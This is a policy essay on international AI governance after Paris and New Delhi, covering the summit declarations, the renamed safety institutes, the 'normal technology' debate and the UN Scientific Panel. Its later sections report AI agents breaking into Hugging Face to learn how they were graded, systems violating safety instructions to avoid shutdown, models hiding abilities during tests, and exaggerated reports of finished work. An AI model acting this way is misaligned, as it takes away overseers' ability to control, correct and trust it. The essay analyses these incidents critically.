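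One reply is that the summits never bound anyone. The Bletchley Declaration set no limits on any system, and the ITU cites a civil society tracker showing that only six companies had fully met the Seoul commitments. Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, doubted that a global text could matter much. He told TIME that companies develop frontier AI almost entirely in the United States, with a little in China, so nothing forces these countries to coordinate with anyone else (Perrigo, 2026, *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*).

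But a voluntary promise can become the starting point for a rule. The drafters of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI built on commitments that companies had made at the summits, according to Velasco and colleagues. The code is also voluntary, but it helps developers comply with the AI Act, which is law. The finished version directs them to assess four risks by default, including loss of control, as Bruun and colleagues explain. Officials can reuse a summit text like this only if it contains something specific.

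### What ninety governments signed in New Delhi

India's AI Impact Summit, the fourth in the series, ran from 16 to 21 February 2026. Delegates came from over 100 countries, and more than 20 heads of state attended, according to IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. India also let in the public, and about 300,000 people came. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) describes the event as more of a trade show than a policy conference.

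India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries that endorsed the New Delhi declaration, along with the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The declaration does not contain the words "safety", "risk" or "frontier". One of the summit's seven working groups was called "Safe and Trusted AI", but the matching heading in the declaration is "Secure and Trusted AI". Under that heading, the signatories noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". They recognised the importance of security, industry-led voluntary measures, technical solutions, and policies "that enable innovation". They also recognised the Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice.

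The New Delhi declaration mentions neither misinformation nor new pathogens, although Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* reported that it struck a cautious tone on such safety risks. The Seoul ministers had written about chemical and biological weapons, deception and models that copy themselves. Even in Paris, the signatories had commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments that companies made there. The New Delhi declaration does not refer to any earlier summit. Compared with the Seoul statement, it is a clear retreat, although more than three times as many states signed it.

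The declaration's weaker language on security was settled before the leaders arrived. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft that officials circulated on 10 February, contains the same security passage, word for word, as the final text. Governments therefore did not remove stronger language in the last days of bargaining, though the draft does not show whether anyone had proposed it earlier.

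The list of signatories was the summit's main diplomatic success. The United States and Britain, which had refused to sign in Paris, signed in New Delhi, as did China and Russia. It was the first declaration since Bletchley that both the United States and China supported. Brookings takes the American signature as a sign that the United States may accept voluntary, non-binding cooperation. But Michael Kratsios, the White House official who led for the United States, said the same week that "we totally reject global governance of AI". China signed although it was nearly absent from the summit, which coincided with the Chinese New Year. A government could sign this text without changing any policy, so the long list of signatories is weak evidence of what governments were willing to do.

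The companies' promises also shifted away from safety. In Seoul, they had promised not to deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below a level they had defined. In New Delhi, their voluntary "frontier AI commitments" were about sharing data on how people use AI and improving AI in under-represented languages. Perrigo noted that the commitments did not overtly mention earlier attempts to coordinate on risk. The lead organiser, Abhishek Singh, wanted the usage data so that governments could plan training for workers, which is a reasonable aim but unrelated to whether a model is safe to release.

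The governments' text left out the danger, or at least the upheaval, that AI companies were describing, even as their leaders made larger predictions than ever. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in New Delhi that early forms of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said artificial general intelligence could arrive within five years. In early February, Anthropic and OpenAI had warned that they could no longer rule out serious risks from their latest models, according to Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much*.

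Researchers had expected little. Nicolas Miailhe, who co-founded AI Safety Connect and co-wrote the 2025 memo, told Transformer before the New Delhi summit that he feared "a dilution of what was started at Bletchley". Free Malaysia Today (2026) reported that Stuart Russell, who had accused the drafters of the Paris text of extraordinary negligence, called the New Delhi commitments "not completely inconsequential". In his view, making some commitments mattered more than what they contained, and he urged countries to develop binding ones. Since the New Delhi text contains even less on catastrophic risk than the Paris text, Russell's milder reaction probably reflects lower expectations.

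### Safety work beside the summit

Singh rejected the charge of neglect, telling Transformer that the safety and security of frontier models "remain on the table". He added that "the conversations have moved on from Bletchley Park" and that over the previous two years "the worst has not come true". The last argument is weak, because the fear at Bletchley was mostly about systems that did not exist yet.

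Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist who co-chaired the Safe and Trusted AI working group, gave a fuller defence in *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026), a podcast that Nidhi Singh hosts for Carnegie India. Singh and Ravindran disputed the account that India had moved away from safety and left frontier risk behind. Ravindran joined the UN Scientific Panel after the summit, so taking part in the Indian process did not exclude him from the scientific assessment of risk.

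Safety specialists were more active in New Delhi than the declaration suggests. Bengio presented the second International AI Safety Report. AI Safety Connect held a closed-door briefing on the second day, where speakers argued that safety had to grow as fast as capability, according to Voice&Data. The non-profit Partnership on AI published two reports on AI assurance (ways to show that a system is trustworthy) and discussed them with Google DeepMind and the Frontier Model Forum. Researchers from Africa, Asia and Latin America planned to launch a network for safety research in their own regions.

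Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment denies that bringing in more countries dilutes the safety agenda. He thinks the rest of the world will join only an agenda it has helped to build. He also points out that smallpox eradication and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer came about through untidy, gradual progress. But the protocol also supports the opposing case that Velasco and colleagues had made for a focused agenda. They argued that it succeeded partly because its scope was so clear, since governments knew which chemicals they were phasing out.

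Some people in New Delhi were working on safety, as the side events show, but the critics were making a narrower claim about what governments sign. Paris had side events too, and Campos and Touzet thought the ones on risk management showed real progress. The texts from both summits left this work out.

Another reply is that the summit series has value because it continues. An unnamed governance expert told Transformer that if something bad happened by 2029 or so, governments would be grateful to have a summit already scheduled. This is sensible insurance, but it works better if officials still remember how to negotiate about frontier risk when they need to.

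### Plans for Geneva

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026) and the Swiss government. The Geneva theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives two priorities: using AI for prosperity and progress for all, and fostering its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The announcement brings back the word "safe" but does not mention frontier AI, severe risks or the Seoul commitments.

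The Swiss plans leave more room for frontier risk than the Indian text did. The government has kept the framework open so it can respond to new developments, and it is holding consultations before the summit. Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026) describes one in May 2026, where Swiss officials explained their plans and listened to groups from five regions. The government's delegate for the summit is Fabiola Gianotti, a physicist who ran the European laboratory CERN until 2025 and has long experience of scientific cooperation between states.

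The growing gap between summits is a bigger problem. Six months passed between Bletchley and Seoul, nine between Seoul and Paris, and twelve between Paris and New Delhi. The gap before Geneva is sixteen months. The UN Scientific Panel estimated in its first report that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, agents at the time of the Geneva summit would handle tasks roughly five to sixteen times as long as at the time of New Delhi. Velasco and colleagues had recommended annual summits with smaller technical and ministerial meetings in between. A year and a half later, governments had no such arrangement.

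In July 2026 several of the same authors updated the memo in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026). They credit the Paris and New Delhi summits with drawing in more countries, but note that each host still sets its own agenda and that the secretariat remains improvised. They again call for a separate track, so that wider participation does not displace work on frontier AI. As long as each host sets the agenda, Switzerland could restore frontier AI to it in 2027 and the Emirates could remove it in 2028.

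### New names for the safety institutes

The British and American governments set up AI safety institutes after Bletchley to test advanced models. Both have since dropped "safety" from the institutes' names. BABL AI's *International AI Safety Coalition Renames Itself to Emphasize AI Evaluation Science* describes how the British institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, with a sharper focus on national security. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) introduced it as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science".

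The international network of AI safety institutes also dropped "safety" from its name. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the European Commission, had founded it in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding mission statement, ISED Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), describes the members as technical organisations that "aim to advance AI safety". After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports that the members confirmed a change of mandate as well as of name.

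The American institute's mandate changed along with its name. CAISI was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). Loss of control is not among the examples, and the word "demonstrable" makes it hard to add. Testers can already show that a model gives useful help with a cyberattack, but for loss of control they can show only separate abilities that might contribute to it, and people disagree about what those abilities prove. CAISI was also told to oppose burdensome regulation by other countries, an order that could conflict with its testing if the results ever supported such regulation.

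The best reply to this view is that the institutes kept testing models. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (MacKenzie) includes a statement welcoming the US institute's renaming as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". The renamed body, CAISI, became the government's main contact for companies that want to test their models, according to NIST (2025), the standards agency that houses it. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. Its predecessor had signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, so by 2026 CAISI had agreements with more developers than the original institute had.

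The British institute also kept working on loss of control. In August 2026 it reported unauthorised actions by AI agents, which bear directly on whether people can control such agents. The network met in Seoul and published shared advice on evaluation, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. The Singapore Consensus had already called for better measurement.

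The critics are only partly right about the institutes. Technical work on frontier risk survived and in some ways grew, but it became less clear what a government would do with an alarming result, since neither a measurement network nor a voluntary testing agreement obliges anyone to hold back a model. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary system for giving the government early access to frontier models and put agencies other than CAISI in charge of it. It was unclear whether CAISI's evaluations would have any part in that system.

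### The G7 and the International AI Safety Report

The G7 countries had their own scheme for advanced AI, the Hiroshima AI Process, under which they agreed on principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers in 2023. The OECD later added a framework for companies to report how they manage risks, and G7 ministers oversaw an update to it in May 2026. When G7 leaders met in Évian, France, from 15 to 17 June, they adopted nine declarations, none of which mentioned the process, as Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) point out in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

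The G7 leaders had lunch with executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies, and discussed AI infrastructure, supply chains and the sharing of incident reports. They also made detailed commitments on children's safety, such as adapting chatbots to a user's age and acting together against AI-generated images of child abuse. They were evidently willing to sign specific text about a harm that voters already recognised.

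The leaders did not mention the Hiroshima process, but that did not end it. Companies can still file reports with the OECD, and leaders do not list every existing scheme each year. But a voluntary scheme depends on leaders' attention, because a company that stops reporting faces no penalty except embarrassment. The Évian texts are therefore evidence that the process had become a low priority, but not that governments had abandoned it.

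Government support for the International AI Safety Report is harder to judge. The 2025 Singapore Consensus counts 33 governments behind the report, while the 2026 edition gives 29. The first edition's advisory panel had nominees from 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD, which also makes 33. If the 2026 figure covers only countries, the number of countries fell by one, but if it includes international organisations, the total fell by four.

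Either way, the change is too small and too uncertain to show that governments were deserting the report. Which countries stopped backing it would matter more than how many, since losing one that is home to frontier developers would be worse than losing several others. Backing was also a limited commitment, since governments nominated experts to advise on the report but did not undertake to act on its findings.

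### The cost of many forums

The 2025 memo also warned that parallel efforts with different aims and members could draw political attention away from the summits. Within about six weeks in the summer of 2026, officials could attend the G7 summit, an American-led meeting on technology supply chains, the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, two further UN events in the same week, and China's World AI Conference. The laureates' assembly in Rome took place in the same period.

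Governments and large companies can send different people to each meeting, but the scientists who work on frontier risk are a much smaller group, so the same people appear repeatedly. Bengio chaired the International AI Safety Report, co-chaired the UN Scientific Panel, helped plan the Singapore Consensus, co-founded the dialogues that produced the Shanghai statement and spoke for the Global Call. Scientists spend time on speeches, drafts and comments for each new venue, and they would otherwise spend some of that time on research or on following up the last set of promises.

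Having many forums also let governments avoid discussing frontier risk by choosing the forum that required least of them, just as scientists had moved to friendlier venues to raise the subject. In September 2025 the United States rejected the UN's Global Dialogue in the Security Council and skipped its launch the next day. It sent only a working-level official to the first session in July 2026. Two weeks before that session, it had hosted its own summit, where it and 34 other countries signed a joint statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI. China was building a World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries, none of them Western, agreed to establish.

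The Paris signatories reaffirmed their commitment to the UN panel and dialogue, but the New Delhi declaration a year later mentioned neither. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) takes this omission as a sign that parallel initiatives may develop in isolation.

There is a good case for having several forums, though. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) argues that smaller and regional gatherings are more promising than huge summits. Lucia Velasco, the memo's lead author, asked what incentive an AI superpower would have to discuss national security with a country far behind it in AI development. She thought it would make no sense to examine signs of rogue behaviour in a new model with every government in the room. One participant in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues suggested that the UN could coordinate existing bodies without writing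 new rules. Other participants thought that the forums were beginning to describe the risks in similar terms, partly because they relied on the same scientific reports.

Shared reports help keep separate forums from contradicting one another about the facts, but they don't give anyone the job of asking the American and Chinese governments, in the same meeting, what they have done about the risks since the last one. The core group that Velasco and colleagues proposed would have had that job. It would also have been one more forum, and both governments would have had to prefer it to the ones they were already building for themselves.

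## The view that frontier risk should not lead the agenda

Some governments and researchers were glad that the summits had moved away from frontier risk. Tasioulas and his Oxford colleagues had welcomed the change at Paris. A year later *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described New Delhi as a "decisive shift from focusing on theoretical hazards to spreading AI's benefits". Supporters of the change had different reasons and were not always allies. For instance, many poorer countries wanted more AI, while some human rights researchers doubted that it would help those countries.

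### Access, skills and computing power

About 2.2 billion people have no internet connection. The United States has roughly 75% of the capacity in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to UN Scientific Panel figures that Tanner and colleagues cite. For most other governments, the immediate worry is missing out on better medicine, teaching and farming from AI. The New Delhi signatories agreed that affordable access to AI resources "would be critical to enabling all countries to develop, adopt and deploy AI", as quoted in Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026).

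Several leaders made this case at the UN General Assembly in September 2026. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects their statements. Nigeria said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." Bangladesh asked for technology transfer and training. The Democratic Republic of Congo backed a proposed fund for building skills and infrastructure, and pointed out that AI hardware depends on minerals such as cobalt, which the country mines. Mia Mottley, prime minister of Barbados, argued on grounds of fairness that a technology affecting every state needs rules "that every State has had the opportunity to shape".

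Pakistan took calls to slow frontier AI seriously but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". It had recent reason to worry. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide, then reversed the order after 18 days, so customers abroad lost and regained access because of one foreign government's decisions. The following month in Geneva, the ambassador of China, which has its own AI products to offer, said that countries should be free to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides", as Xinhua reported in *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026).

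Campaigners have turned the complaint about unequal power into a legal principle. In its written submission *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the Global Digital Justice Forum asked governments to adopt "common but differentiated responsibilities", a phrase from climate law. There it means that all states must protect the climate, but rich states, which caused most of the emissions, must do more. Applied to AI, the principle would give poorer countries more freedom to develop and put the heaviest duties on the countries that build frontier models. It is therefore an argument about how to divide responsibility for safety, and gives no reason to neglect it.

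The case for access is also not evidence that frontier risk is small. A pandemic engineered with AI's help would reach countries that have no frontier models, and countries with the weakest hospitals would probably suffer most. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) of Digital Futures Lab, an Indian research group, criticize the argument for assuming that more access to AI is always good. They argue that this assumption hides the question of who profits when a "brittle and risky technology" spreads.

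### Harms that have already happened

Aneja and Gupta think many of the harms discussed in Geneva needed action rather than more discussion, because researchers and affected communities had documented them for years. They criticise both the Dialogue and the UN panel for rarely naming the companies or governments responsible, and note that the Dialogue barely discussed domestic surveillance or the use of AI in war.

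A central argument for this view is that talk of AI escaping control can make harm sound like something machines do by themselves, rather than something people are responsible for. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) approves of one sentence in the panel's report: "the primary drivers of harm are design and deployment decisions". Because people make those decisions, regulators and courts know whom to question.

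Governments also have existing rules they can apply. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) list the EU's AI Act, the UNESCO recommendation, a Council of Europe convention and China's binding rules on algorithms. They fear that dismissing such rules as unfit for frontier models encourages governments to improvise, and they cite the June order to Anthropic as an example.

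If governments act only on documented harm, however, they will always be too late to prevent irreversible harm. The UN panel similarly noted that evidence may become clear only after the time to act has passed. The argument also relies on a sharper distinction between present and future harm than actually exists. The panel documented links between severe mental health problems and chatbots that tell users what they want to hear. Rewarding a model for pleasing people could produce both this behavior and the exaggerated reports of finished work that Greenblatt described.

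### "Normal technology" after the incidents of 2026

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have developed the fullest case against the catastrophic scenarios. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it as *AI as Normal Technology* two months after the Paris summit. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They reject the view of AI as "akin to a separate species", highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent.

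In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan applied this view to risk in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*. They argued that AI changes the economy slowly because firms have to build products, reorganise work and comply with regulations. Attackers can skip those steps, so the danger from misuse depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather strengthen defences throughout society than try to keep dangerous models from spreading. Nuclear non-proliferation was partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, but the core techniques for building AI are well known and rivals can catch up within months.

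They also set a high bar for what they call extraordinary intervention. A measure is more extraordinary if it restricts activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, if it burdens people who are not directly responsible, or if it bypasses normal lawmaking. Holding back a model because criminals might misuse it would do at least the first two. But they thought voluntary testing before release could be useful, because it gives defenders time to prepare. A month earlier, the scientists at the IDAIS meeting in London had asked for much the same, but they wanted the law to require it.

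Then, in the summer, hundreds of OpenAI agents got internet access during a test and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, to find out how they were being graded. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, published on 14 September, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admitted that they had paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and test models. They had also been "too confident that companies would take basic control precautions" and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking.

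They still hold their main thesis. They see the incidents as mainly a security problem and believe that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they want more investment in controlling agents, which they expect to achieve more than further alignment work. They also argue that the incidents support their view that AI develops without sudden jumps, because the world learned about "rogue" agents while those agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces.

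The last argument is incomplete, because agents that hide well do not appear in the record. The admissions also weaken the case more than they seem to. Slow adoption protects people from products reaching the market, but not from a model that misbehaves inside the company before release. And if companies neglect basic precautions, governments have more reason to require them, which Kapoor and Narayanan partly accept by calling for urgent policy changes.

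Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* had complained in July that few people were ready to face what the attack implied. Its author disclosed being engaged to an Anthropic employee. Another critic, in the LessWrong forum post *AI is not normal technology*, called the view of AI as merely a new tool "deeply wrong" but thought the policy conclusions might still be correct, because the West must not slow its defences while its adversaries advance.

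### What 1,500 submissions can show

Before the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva in July 2026, its organisers consulted governments, companies and others for six months and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, and most other groups ranked safety first, according to IT-Online, a South African news site. Transparency, accountability and human oversight also ranked high.

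The consultation form asked respondents to choose up to four of seven themes, according to the question reproduced in the OECD's reply (2026). If the organisers ranked the themes by counting these choices, the result shows how many respondents cared about each theme, but not how much. Suppose 100 organisations reply. Sixty care most about capacity-building and add safety as their fourth choice, and the other forty choose safety but not capacity-building. Safety gets 100 votes and capacity-building gets 60, although most of the respondents care more about capacity-building. Similarly, the governments' ranking does not mean that they rejected safety, since they could choose it alongside other themes. The consultation therefore does not support a neat division between officials who wanted technology and everyone else, who wanted protection.

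The "safety" option was also broad. It read "safe, secure and trustworthy AI", and none of the seven options named frontier risk, so a respondent worried about biased hiring software would have chosen the same option as one worried about loss of control. The OECD explained its interest in safe AI mainly in terms of transparency, accountability and human oversight. The think tank CFG chose safety along with human rights, and proposed common audit methods covering labour and people's thinking as well as security. The results are therefore weak evidence of support for the Shanghai or red-lines proposals.

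The respondents were volunteers, with civil society the largest group, so they are not a representative sample of world opinion. But Aneja and Gupta report that more than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa. Those regions have about a hundred governments, so if each replied at most once, more than 600 submissions came from other people and organisations there. This makes it hard to dismiss the preference for safety as purely Western, though it does not prove that Asian and African groups shared it. Campaigners in poorer countries did not oppose capacity-building either. The Global South Alliance's *Priorities for the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) asked for financing and capacity-building as well as stronger accountability for technology companies.

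The governments' ranking is probably the better guide to what the UN will adopt, because governments vote. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a summary from the UN's digital office (ODET), gives the four areas of emerging agreement that the Dialogue's co-chairs listed afterwards: AI's promise for development, the divides between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and international cooperation. The list does not include catastrophic risk or loss of control.

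### Who speaks for science

Researchers from 11 countries met in Singapore in 2025 and from 13 in 2026, out of 193 UN members. The Shanghai group was even smaller, and in both cases the organisers chose whom to invite. The African Observatory on Responsible AI's *Submission to the UN call for written input* argues that AI's opportunities and challenges in Africa differ from those elsewhere. The Tech Global Institute complained that richer countries' priorities still dominate the debate, according to CADE's *Civil society submission urges UN AI dialogue to prioritise Global Majority*. It asked for regional audit units and for tests in more languages. Such tests would also help with frontier risk, since people can ask for weapons advice in any language.

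The organisers can reply that few countries build frontier AI, and that the truth of claims such as those made in Shanghai about deception does not depend on who signed them. This defence is weaker for the Singapore Consensus, because research priorities depend partly on values. So does the acceptable level of risk, which the red-lines campaigners want governments to decide.

The UN Scientific Panel seemed to solve this problem. Its 40 members come from all five UN regions, and the UN selected them from more than 2,600 candidates after an open call. *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, says the panel was also designed to be free from undue influence by governments, companies and the UN itself. But on 8 July 2026, the day after the Geneva meeting, Tucker and colleagues argued that the panel had not yet shown it was independent.

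Critics pointed out that member states had appointed the panel and that it reports on a political timetable. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund had paid for its work, but the panel had not published the amounts, the conditions or its members' interests. Its report said that "no member endorses every point" but did not explain where the members disagreed. The report also warned that developers often assess their own systems, yet it relied heavily on developers' evidence for its claims about what AI can do.

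Tucker and colleagues' complaint about priorities is the most relevant to frontier risk. They found that the panel had emphasised catastrophic risk and given much less space to the harms and inequalities caused by existing systems. This emphasis matched the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members. Tucker and colleagues wanted the panel to explain how it had chosen its topics, so that readers could tell whether the emphasis came from the evidence or from its members' interests. They did not doubt these members' integrity or claim that anyone had captured the panel.

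Other critics read the same report differently. Aneja and Gupta thought that the concentration of power, the needs of poorer countries and harm to human rights were clear themes throughout. In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) noted the report's evidence of human rights violations and of growing harm to women and children. One of those colleagues, Tatjana Titareva, had also co-written the critique with Tucker. The charge of imbalance is therefore open to dispute, and it is much weaker than the charge of missing information.

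Tucker and colleagues proposed that the panel publish its methods, deliberations and disagreements. They also wanted a standing committee on conflicts of interest, pooled funding, and a firewall between the scientists and the UN office that hosts their secretariat. Some of this would be hard to fit into a yearly report, since the UN's climate panel takes six or seven years over each assessment to allow for extensive review. Declarations of interest would take much less time. Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and the critique was meant to improve the panel. The Manushya Foundation, a human rights organisation, thought the panel redundant because UNESCO and the ITU already did similar work.

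### One list for both agendas

Some campaigners tried to settle the argument by listing human rights abuses and catastrophic risks together, as the Global Call had done. After the Geneva meeting, civil society groups proposed red lines for social scoring, manipulative design and lethal force, and for AI that worsens chemical, biological or nuclear threats, according to CADE's *Civil society read-out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*. The IISD, a sustainable development institute, reported that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, named safety, red lines, capacity and transparency as his priorities at the meeting.

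The two agendas overlap in places. Hickok and colleagues trace the demand for red lines partly to a 2021 report from the UN's human rights office, published four years before the Global Call, which recommended banning AI applications that cannot comply with human rights law. Capacity-building can also serve both agendas. The Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* asked governments to build technical, institutional and human rights capacities, and a regulator with trained staff could investigate a biased welfare system as well as a dangerous model.

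Even with a shared list, governments still have to decide what to do first and how much evidence they need before they restrict a company. Kapoor and Narayanan want strong justification for any restriction imposed before harm has been demonstrated, while the Shanghai signatories want developers to show that their models are safe.

The two agendas conflict most directly over models that anyone can download. The Singapore and London scientists were especially wary of these models. But for a country that cannot afford to train its own, they may be the cheapest way to build AI services that no foreign company or government can switch off. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought China had helped other countries more by releasing such models than through its diplomatic commitments. A rule delaying their release could protect Nigerian hospitals from some cyberattacks,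 but it would also delay Nigerian developers' access to the models.

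## Whether the UN and national leaders took up the proposals

Governments that wanted access to AI and scientists who wanted limits on it could both make their case at the United Nations. On 26 August 2025, the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which created two AI bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, or UN Scientific Panel, assesses the evidence, and governments discuss how to respond at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

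The scientists who regrouped after Paris cannot be credited with creating either body. The Assembly's president, Annalena Baerbock (2025), in *Remarks by the President of the General Assembly*, traced both to the Global Digital Compact, which governments had adopted in 2024. The Global Call for AI Red Lines opened almost four weeks after the resolution. Scientists made their proposals in a venue that governments were already setting up, and whether governments then adopted any of those proposals is harder to determine.

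### Evidence without recommendations

The panel's 40 members include two from the United States, two from China and one from Russia, all serving in a personal capacity. They publish a report every year and shorter briefs on urgent subjects. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), both the reports and the briefs must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". A UN office coordinates the secretariat, but the UN does not review or approve the findings.

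This gives the panel more freedom than the UN's climate panel, whose summaries governments approve line by line, and it can also work faster. But no government has agreed to the AI panel's findings, so a minister can ignore them without going back on anything the government has accepted.

Tanner and colleagues report that the panel's co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, declined to make policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise its work on evidence. Their reasoning has some merit, since a government that dislikes a recommendation has a motive to attack the evidence behind it. Both co-chairs had also already backed the Global Call, so critics could easily have accused them of using the panel to promote it.

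But the rule leaves a gap between evidence and policy, which is especially wide for frontier risk. Scientists can report that nobody knows how to guarantee an agent's obedience, but governments have to decide how much of that risk to accept, because that is a question of values. Most countries lack the expertise to assess frontier models, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). The governments that most need advice therefore receive evidence and have to work out the policy themselves.

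In places the panel came close to giving advice anyway. It called AI agents "a step change that demands action" and listed needs such as closer work with critical infrastructure operators, evaluation standards that keep up with deployment, and measurable human oversight. It also described a UN-based platform as "one promising option" for continuous talks between frontier developers, governments and scientists.

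The resolution confines both bodies to non-military matters, so the panel left out autonomous weapons and the malicious military use of chemical and biological technologies. It did consider private groups, and reported that AI is gradually lowering the expertise needed to develop and use engineered germs, but that scientists still poorly understand how large the danger is.

The same limit affects the red-lines campaign. Two of the Global Call's examples, a ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons and a ban on autonomous weapons, are outside the Dialogue's mandate, so participants could not have agreed on the whole list at the session.

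The Dialogue's future is also less secure than the panel's. The panel has a three-year remit, while the General Assembly has approved only two sessions of the Dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026 and in New York in May 2027. The panel exists to inform the Dialogue but could outlast it unless governments approve more sessions.

### What the panel reported about loss of control

The panel published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, five days before the Geneva session, and planned a comprehensive one for 2027, according to a United Nations press release (2026). The report concluded that "reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking." The panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents would follow instructions, and growing evidence that some already broke them. In laboratory tests, AI systems had violated safety instructions in order to avoid being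 shut down.

The panel began with the shift from systems that answer questions to agents that act, often with little supervision. People who supervise an agent need to know what it can do and whether it will behave, but the tests for this are unreliable. Developers design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. A model may also recognise a test and hide a dangerous ability. The panel concluded that existing oversight cannot adequately manage the risk of losing control of these systems, which grows as people give them more freedom to act.

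Using AI to build AI could make this worse. Developers reportedly use AI to generate 75% of their new code. Some forecasters expect better systems to speed up the development of still better ones. The panel thought this feedback loop would make loss of control more likely, because systems that might outsmart people are harder to control. On one set of AI research tasks, agents outperformed human researchers on work that took up to two hours, but succeeded less often on eight-hour tasks. The panel treated these results as a minimum, because the systems had improved since the tests.

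Much of this matches what scientists had said in Singapore and Shanghai. In 2025 the Shanghai signatories had claimed that some systems already undermined their creators' efforts to control them. A year later the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote that deception "is increasingly observed in practice" and could disrupt safety evaluations. It also noted that developers set their own thresholds for holding back models, with no standard tests or outside verification. The Shanghai signatories had wanted governments to fix this.

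The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because Bengio signed the Shanghai statement and also co-chairs the panel, and the panel's passage on deception cites one source, a survey of examples published in 2024. The panel added more authority than new evidence to the claim. Still, its members came from every UN region and affirmed that they broadly agreed with the findings, although no member had to endorse every point. The organisers of the Shanghai meeting could not show support of that kind because they chose their own guests.

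In July the panel named the environment, child safety and governance instruments as possible subjects for later briefs. But its first brief was about loss of control. The panel published it on 21 September, in response to the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face.

In the brief, loss of control means that people cannot "reliably" steer or stop an AI system. The word "reliably" matters because people may stop a system once without being able to count on doing so again. The panel found that ending this incident did not guarantee that people would keep control of more capable agents.

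Bengio named three conditions that researchers had expected to produce such a loss: an agent has a goal its makers did not intend, it can pursue that goal, and its surroundings let it do so. He said all three had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". This answers the objection that most of the evidence available in 2025 came from artificial tests.

The panel offered two explanations, with different consequences for policy. The more immediate is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices and that safeguards were not keeping pace with capabilities. If that is the full explanation, better security would solve much of the problem, as Kapoor and Narayanan argue. The more serious explanation is that today's training can produce agents that pursue their own goals, knowingly break safety rules and hide what they have done. In that case, safeguards that work today may fail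 once agents can understand and plan around them.

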